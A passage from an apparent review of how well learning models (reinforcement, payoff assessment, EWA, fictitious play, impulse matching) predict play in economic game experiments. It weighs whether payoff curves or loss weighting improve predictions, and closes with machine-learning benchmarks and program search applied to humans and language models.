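| Fictitious play with noise, 4 parameters | 8.4 | 4.8 | 10.3 | |
| Reinforcement, 3 parameters | 7.7 | 4.6 | 9.3 | |

Erev and Roth concluded that even the one-parameter model robustly outperforms equilibrium. It does on average, but the advantage comes from the five Suppes–Atkinson games. In the other seven, equilibrium was closer to the data than one-parameter reinforcement and about as close as payoff assessment. The one-parameter models lost almost no accuracy when predicting a new game, as one would expect with only one parameter to fit.

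The parameter of the payoff-assessment model doesn't carry over well from one game to another. Across all 12 games, the best weight on the newest payoff was 0.01, so an attraction moved only 1% of the way toward each new payoff. When Sarin and Vahid fitted each game separately, the best weight ranged from 0.004 to 0.979, and the typical error fell from 9.6 to 6.6 points. A learner with a weight of 0.979 judges an action almost entirely by its most recent payoff. The single weight fitted to all 12 games therefore describes learning poorly in several of them.

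Giving the learners more widely spread starting attractions reduced the error of payoff assessment to 8.4 points. This reduction was larger than the difference in error between the two simple rules, payoff assessment and reinforcement.

Sarin and Vahid objected to scoring models on averages over blocks of rounds, because the ranking can depend on the block length. They instead compared the predicted and observed distributions of choices round by round in an experiment by O'Neill with 25 pairs and 105 rounds. For the row players, a statistical test rejected the payoff assessment model in 32 rounds, the reinforcement model in 30 and equilibrium in 9. Chance would produce about five rejections. In Erev and Roth's new experiment, which used a Suppes–Atkinson game, the same test rejected equilibrium far more often than either learning model.

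Neither simple rule applies a curve to payoffs. Erev and Roth's version subtracts the smallest possible payoff to keep attractions from turning negative, but this only moves the zero point. The collection could hardly have tested a curve anyway, because in eight of the 12 games a player could earn only two different amounts in a round. In those games, as in Shafran's lottery games, a curve would change only the unit and zero point of the payoff scale. Neither change affects Sarin and Vahid's learners, because they draw their starting attractions from the range between the lowest and highest payoffs. Under the reinforcement rule, a curve would change only the size of a win relative to the starting attractions.

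### Games drawn at random

Those 12 games were not chosen as a representative sample. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, noted that equilibrium predictions were much less accurate for some experimenters' games than for others'. They therefore drew 40 two-player games at random from all constant-sum games with two actions each and a single, randomized equilibrium. The players' choices determined each player's probability of winning 4 cents. One pair played each of 30 games for 500 rounds, and the modelers used these games to estimate parameters. Nine pairs played each of the other 10 games, which the modelers used to test the models.

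To make the errors easier to interpret, they asked how many pairs one would have to watch to predict a new pair equally well. Let $S^2$ be the variance between pairs who play the same game. The average of $m$ other pairs misses a new pair by $S^2+S^2/m$ in mean squared error. If a model's error is $M$, the two predictions are equally good when

$$m=\frac{S^2}{M-S^2}.$$

The table gives mean squared errors for the share of rounds in which a player chose an action. Erev and colleagues use the name "reinforcement learning" for the model described here as payoff assessment with logit choice.

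| Model | Error on 30 fitted games | Error on 10 new games | Equivalent number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff assessment with logit choice | 0.0223 | 0.0274 | 13.6 |
| The same, sensitivity adjusted to payoff variability | 0.0215 | 0.0273 | 14.0 |
| Fictitious play with noise | 0.0239 | 0.0287 | 8.9 |
| The same, sensitivity adjusted to payoff variability | 0.0270 | 0.0274 | 13.6 |
| EWA | 0.0211 | 0.0284 | 8.7 |
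| Impulse balance, losses count 1.5 times | 0.0333 | 0.0293 | 6.8 |
| Impulse balance, losses count double | 0.0338 | 0.0303 | 5.3 |
| Equilibrium | 0.0389 | 0.0572 | 0.8 |

Observing a single pair was more useful for predicting play than knowing the equilibrium. EWA, which has five parameters, fitted the first 30 games best but predicted the new games slightly less well than payoff assessment, which has two parameters. The differences among the learning models are small, and Erev and colleagues emphasize them much less than the gap between the learning models and equilibrium.

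The adjustment for variability makes learners less sensitive to payoffs when recent payoffs have varied a lot. Comparing the rows with and without it tests the effect of scaling payoffs, not of curving them. The adjustment made almost no difference to how well payoff assessment predicted play over the 500 rounds, and it somewhat improved the predictions of fictitious play.

None of the learning models includes a payoff curve. Because these games have only one prize, play in them could not have revealed such a curve in a learner who stores wins and losses.

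### When subjects see only their own earnings

Chen and Khoroshilov (2003), in *Learning under limited information*, used games in which subjects knew only their own available actions and what they had earned. Some of the data came from a coordination experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin. Five subjects each chose one of 101 actions, numbered here from 0 to 1. If $M$ is the group's median, a subject who chose $e$ earned

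$$0.5-\left|\,e-\omega M(1-M)\right|.$$

With $\omega=3.87$, everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 0.74 are both equilibria, and each pays everyone 0.5. The groups' medians always converged to 0.74. Ordinary best responses would swing away from it. If the last median was 0.70, the best response is 0.81, and if everyone keeps best responding, the next two choices are 0.59 and 0.94. A learner who moves gradually toward choices that have paid well avoids these swings.

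Chen and Khoroshilov fitted three learning rules to two groups for each value of $\omega$ and predicted play in the remaining groups. They used a score in which 0 is a perfect prediction and random choice among the 101 actions gets 0.990. The average scores for the predicted groups were 0.915 for payoff assessment, 0.951 for a modified EWA and 0.977 for reinforcement. The scores are close together because it is hard to predict one action out of 101. Payoff assessment did about as well as a forecaster who could always narrow the 101 actions down to 12, compared with 20 for EWA and more than 40 for reinforcement. All three rules predicted better when a payoff also changed the attractions of neighboring actions.

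The models ranked the same way in a game where two players shared a production cost and neither player's cost depended on demands larger than their own. When the cost was instead split in proportion to demand, no model predicted much better than chance. Under this rule, each player's experiments changed the other's payoffs, so play never settled.

All three models used plain payoffs, and Chen and Khoroshilov did not compare them with curved versions. Their coordination game would also be poorly suited to studying risk attitude, because both equilibria give the same payoffs, so players don't face Ann and Bob's choice between a better outcome and a safer one.

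### Predicting the next choice

Nyarko and Schotter (2000), in *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to belief learning. Reinforcement models need only a record of payoffs, which the experimenter has, but belief learning models need the subjects' beliefs, which researchers usually replace with an average of the opponent's past choices. Nyarko and Schotter instead asked subjects for their beliefs. Before each of 60 rounds of a two-action constant-sum game, subjects wrote down the probability that their opponent would choose each action, and they earned money for accuracy.

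The table shows the average squared error in predicting a subject's choice. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

| Model | Same opponent throughout | New opponent each round |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs stated by the subjects | 0.126 | 0.121 |
| EWA | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| Beliefs from past play, fitted weights | 0.206 | 0.182 |
| Fictitious play | 0.228 | 0.198 |
| Reinforcement | 0.247 | 0.235 |

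The stated beliefs also did much better at predicting when subjects would switch. The other models' predictions hardly changed while subjects switched back and forth. In a third experiment, subjects did not report beliefs, and the other models predicted their choices about as well as before, so asking for beliefs does not seem to have changed how people played.

This is strong evidence that subjects act on beliefs that simple averages of past play don't capture. But the model can't forecast play in a new game, because it requires each subject to report their beliefs before every choice. Nyarko and Schotter also scored the models on the same choices they used to fit them.

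Their model uses expected payoffs in plain money, and they did not test a curve. Their game would have been a weak test of one, because the row player's threshold for choosing Green barely changes with the curve. The row player should choose Green when the opponent's probability of choosing Green exceeds 0.40 with plain money, 0.41 with square roots and 0.37 with squares. The same method would be far more informative in the running example. If Ann says that Bob will play Risky with probability 0.45 and then chooses Safe, her choice is consistent with a square-root curve but not with plain money.

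Under Nyarko and Schotter's payment for accuracy, only risk-neutral subjects do best by reporting their true beliefs. If such a payment ranges from zero for a completely wrong forecast to a fixed prize for a perfect one, a subject with a square-root curve who believes the probability is 80% would do best to report about 74%. An economist who ignored this would mistake part of the effect of Ann's curve for doubt about what Bob will do.

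### Simulated averages and next choices can disagree

Chmura, Goerg and Selten (2012), in *Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games*, tested the same models in two ways, using data from 864 subjects in 12 matching-pennies games that Xie later used to estimate a payoff curve. First they simulated groups of learners for 200 rounds and compared the average choices with the subjects' choices. Then they gave each model every subject's actual history and scored its prediction of the next choice.

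Their new model, impulse matching, gives the player an impulse after each round toward the action that would have paid more, whether or not they played it. The impulse equals the difference between the two payoffs. The player adds up the impulses toward each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its total. The model computes the impulses from payoffs transformed in the way Xie described, with losses below the guaranteed payoff counted double. It has no free parameters.

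Self-tuning EWA, a version of EWA with one free parameter, did very badly in the simulations. Its learners chose each action about half the time in every game, and it typically missed the subjects' average choices by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 5 for impulse matching. But self-tuning EWA was best at predicting subjects' next choices, with an average squared error of about 0.18, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip. Impulse matching came second.

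The likely reason is that EWA predicts choices well from a real history of play but generates an inaccurate history when simulated. In a simulation, each learner adjusts to the others' inaccurate choices and adds new errors. Chmura and colleagues found that only self-tuning EWA and impulse matching predicted players' next choices better than the average frequencies in the data.

### Counting losses double, with and without

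Chmura and colleagues ran all the models on both the original and the transformed payoffs, because impulse matching might have owed its success to the transformation. Impulse matching and reinforcement predicted average choices better with the transformed payoffs, while self-tuning EWA and action sampling, a rule that best-responds to a random sample of the opponent's past choices, did worse. For reinforcement, the squared distance from the data fell by about 22%, but it still did much worse than impulse matching.

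The first of their 12 games suggests why the transformation helps reinforcement learning. Column can earn 18 by playing Y, while Column's other payoffs are all 8 or 9. Simulated reinforcement learners in that role played X only 35% of the time, compared with 69% for the subjects, because each 18 adds so much to the attraction of Y that the learners keep returning to it. The transformation halves gains above the 8 that Column can guarantee, so the 18 becomes 13 and adds less to Y's attraction. A smooth concave curve would have much the same effect.

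This is a genuine removal test, and its result depends on the learning rule. It applies to simulated averages, not to next choices, and the games have no outcome to coordinate on. In a coordination game, the transformation could matter much more. Suppose losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains. In the running example, Ann gets an impulse of $5/\lambda$ toward Risky when Bob plays Risky and an impulse of 3 toward Safe when he plays Safe. If Bob has played Risky in a share $q$ of past rounds, her odds of playing Risky are

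$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{5}{3\lambda}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With plain money ($\lambda=1$), her odds are higher than the odds in Bob's record, and both players drift toward Risky if Bob learns the same way. With $\lambda=2$, her odds are lower than those in his record, and both drift toward Safe. The direction of drift changes at $\lambda=5/3$, where the kinked curve of Nax and Newton also stops favoring Risky.

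The random games of Erev and colleagues provide an estimate of this number. Impulse balance, the equilibrium version of the same idea, fitted their 30 games best when losses counted 1.5 times as much as gains. That weight also predicted the 10 new games slightly better than a weight of 2 (errors of 0.0293 and 0.0303). They did not report a version that counts gains and losses equally. Ann and Bob move toward Risky with a weight of 1.5 and toward Safe with a weight of 2, yet the two weights predict play in the constant-sum games almost equally well. A model's accuracy in games without coordination therefore gives little guidance on which outcome a pair like Ann and Bob will reach.

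Impulse matching is also unlikely to describe how people play such a game. With $\lambda=2$, once Risky is rare, ten times as many rounds reduce its frequency by only about a third, whereas most laboratory groups settle within a few dozen rounds.

### The market-entry competition

In 2010, Erev, Ert and Roth organized an open competition in which researchers submitted programs to predict play in market-entry games. In these games, each player decides whether to enter a market, and entering pays less when more of the others enter. The organizers ran one set of randomly selected games that researchers could use to fit their models, then judged the submissions on a second set drawn in the same way. The competition therefore tested how well models predict play in new games, though all the games were of one type.

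The organizers' best baseline assumed that people rely on small samples of past experience and tend to repeat their last choice unless the results surprise them. The winning entry, by Wei Chen and coauthors, kept both assumptions and added a limited memory. Chmura and colleagues describe this six-parameter model as a generalization of action sampling with inertia, extra weight on recent rounds and some weight on the overall average. They found that their own subjects repeated the previous choice 74% of the time, and they suggest that adding inertia might improve their models too.

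Both leading models average past payoffs in plain money, so they have no payoff curve to remove, but they can still produce cautious behavior. Suppose Bob plays Risky 45% of the time, and Ann earns 4.6 on average from Risky and 4 from Safe. If she recalls three random rounds and picks the action that would have paid more in them, she chooses Risky only when Bob played it in at least two of the three, which happens 43% of the time. An economist who assumed that she knew the average payoffs could mistake this for risk aversion.

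### Machine-learning benchmarks and program search

A flexible machine-learning algorithm can help show how much room a simpler model leaves for improvement. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness, due to Fudenberg and coauthors:

$$\frac{\text{error of a naive rule}-\text{error of the model}}{\text{error of a naive rule}-\text{lowest achievable error}}.$$

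If people facing the same situation act differently, even the best prediction has some error. When there are many observations of each situation, predicting the average behavior in each one comes close to the lowest achievable error. Otherwise, researchers can use a machine-learning algorithm's error to approximate that minimum.

By a rough calculation for the 10 test games of Erev and colleagues, payoff assessment with logit choice achieves about 94% of the possible reduction in prediction error, with equilibrium as the baseline and the variance between pairs as the lowest achievable error. The model uses plain money payoffs, so a payoff curve could not have improved its predictions of average play in these games much. A curve might help more in games with several different payoffs, or in predicting individual subjects' choices.

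Liang lists several settings in which economic models are nearly complete, including the average rate of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a 2024 paper on that setting, Drew Fudenberg and Gustav Karreskog Rehbinder simulated a simple learning model in which experience affects only how people open each new match. They found that it predicted cooperation about as well as machine-learning algorithms that are harder to interpret. This comparison tests the model as a whole, so it can't show what a payoff curve would add.

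Researchers have also begun to use machine learning to write the models themselves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly propose changes to a program and keeps the ones that score well. The programs had to predict each next move in data from 411 people, who each played up to 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 computer opponents with exploitable habits. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

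The search used half of the recorded games. For the final scores, the researchers fitted each program's parameters to some games in the other half and predicted the moves in the rest. This tests how well a program predicts the next choices of people whose data were not used in the fitting, but not how well it predicts play in a new game. The best program for the human players predicted significantly better than an extended EWA that remembers the last two rounds, and about as well as a neural network.

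Wang and colleagues then looked for the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best. For people, this program keeps a running value for each move, records how often the opponent has played each move, and tends to repeat the last move. It also replaces the payoffs 3, 0 and −1 with three fitted values for a win, a tie and a loss. This payoff transformation has no fixed shape, and the values need not rise with the payoff.

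In the same search on language models, the programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 learn from the payoffs as given, while the program for the smaller GPT OSS 120B multiplies losses by a fitted factor.

Wang and colleagues compared whole programs, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the three fitted values. There is some indirect evidence that these values improve prediction. The search favored simpler programs, so it would probably have selected a program without them if it had found one that predicted equally well. But the search did not try every program, so it may have missed one.

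Deleting the three fitted values would not isolate their effect either, because the program also learns at different speeds from results that are better and worse than expected. Beggs's theorem shows that such a learner can come to value a gamble as a loss-averse person would, so the two speeds could reproduce part of the effect of the deleted values. A proper test would remove the fitted values alone, the difference in speeds alone, and then both, refitting the remaining parameters each time.
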